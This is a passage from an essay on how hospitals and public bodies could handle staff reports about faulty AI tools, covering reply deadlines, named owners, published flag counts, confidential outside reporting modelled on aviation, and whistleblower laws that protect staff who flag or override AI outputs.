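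These are sensible steps, but the published plan doesn't specify a deadline for answering a report or who must answer it. It mentions penalties for staff who misuse the tools but no protection for staff who report problems with them. A clinician who noticed a dangerous error after using a chat tool in a questionable way might worry that reporting the error would mean confessing to misuse.

### Owners, deadlines and published counts

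Naming an owner for each tool's flags would make it clear who should have acted. But the owner could become the next moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. When the VA's inspectors began publishing their findings, the VA's National AI Institute had three staff, and the institute's discussion site had 4,835 active users over 90 days. An owner needs enough staff to investigate flags and the authority to suspend the tool. Flags about the owner's decisions should go to someone else.

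The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers offers a precedent for deadlines. An organisation that receives a report through its internal channel must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Three months is far too long when a patient's care is at stake, though it may be reasonable for a complicated repair.

Critics can fairly object that deadlines encourage quick, empty replies. Robodebt staff repeatedly got answers, and sub-postmasters could always reach a helpline. A useful rule would therefore also require the reply to state what evidence the reviewer examined. A reply such as "We compared your case with the claimant's payslips" would meet that requirement, unlike "Working as intended."

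Published counts could show users that others have flagged problems too. If the Post Office had reported each quarter how many branches disputed a shortfall, and how many of those disputes it had checked against transaction data, sub-postmasters and their lawyers would have had a reason to ask for more information. A hospital could publish the number of outputs, flags, answers and repairs for each tool, and the age of the oldest unanswered flag.

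Such figures are easy to misread, because a hospital that encourages flags will look worse than one that discourages them. Managers judged on the totals might make flagging harder. The age of the oldest unanswered flag is harder to improve that way, although a team could still close difficult flags without resolving them. Lawyers may also object that the figures will help people sue, which is probably true. Ismay's warning in 2010 shows how this argument can lead an organisation to avoid investigating so that it has nothing to disclose. That may reduce its legal risk for a few years while the harm grows.

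### Confidential reporting to an outsider

Aviation has a well-known scheme that lets people report problems to someone other than their employer. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

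In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, arranged for the space agency NASA to collect confidential reports. NASA's analysts can contact the reporter with questions, and they remove identifying details before sharing what they learn. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The FAA waives its penalties for many unintentional violations, but not for crimes or accidents, if the person reports to NASA within ten days.

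A similar scheme would suit AI tools because many hospitals use the same ones. If a nurse at one hospital reported that a sepsis product recommended fluids for dialysis patients, other hospitals could check their own protocols the same week. The Joint Commission's guidance already recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events. A 2005 federal law lets US hospitals send confidential reports to independent patient-safety organisations.

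The comparison with aviation has weak points. A pilot fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. But a nurse is more likely to fear discipline by an employer, which an outside body can't waive. Anonymising a report also makes an AI fault harder to trace, so the outside body would have to get the output, the logs and the software version first.

Confidentiality could also hide evidence from the people who need it, as happened to the sub-postmasters. The 2005 law keeps much of what hospitals send to patient-safety organisations out of lawsuits, although original medical records remain available. A reporting scheme for AI should keep the reporter's name confidential but disclose the fault to everyone who uses the tool.

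### Which staff had legal protection by late 2026?

No general law protected everyone who flagged or overrode an AI tool, but several older laws protected some of them. All the laws in this table were in force by late 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects from retaliation | Limits for someone who doubts an AI output |
|---|---|---|
| US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, 2005 | Staff who report in good faith to a patient-safety organisation, or to their employer so that it can do so | A comment in a feedback box may not qualify |
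| US Whistleblower Protection Act, 1989 | Federal employees, including VA staff, who reveal lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A complaint about an ordinary error may not be serious enough |
| California Health and Safety Code, section 1278.5 | Health-care workers who complain about the quality of care at their facility | Applies in one state |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998 | Workers who reveal dangers to health and safety, broken legal duties or miscarriages of justice | Independent contractors, as many sub-postmasters were, may not count as workers |
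| EU whistleblower directive, 2019, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | People who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned of through work | A wrong output is not always a breach, and most duties for high-risk AI start in December 2027 or later |
| Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 | Current and former public officials who report serious wrongdoing | Excludes mere disagreement with government policy |

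The Australian law was already in force when staff raised their concerns about Robodebt. It may not have helped them much, because managers could treat an objection to income averaging as disagreement with policy. It also protected people who made a formal disclosure better than those who spoke up at a staff meeting. Taylor's complaint was that nobody listened, which even a strong law against retaliation would not fix, because it only stops an employer from punishing people who speak up.

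Employees have less protection when they override an output than when they make a report. The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to let human overseers disregard or override an output, and will require deployers to give those overseers the authority to do so. Both duties are among those postponed, and neither expressly protects an employee from discipline for overriding an output.

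Complete immunity for overrides would go too far, because some alerts are right and ignoring them can kill a patient. Employers could judge an override like any other professional decision, by what the user knew at the time. A good-faith flag deserves stronger protection, since it doesn't change anyone's treatment by itself. A nurse like Ruth should be protected even if she turns out to be wrong, and the hospital should not use her flag against her if she followed the order because its rules required it.
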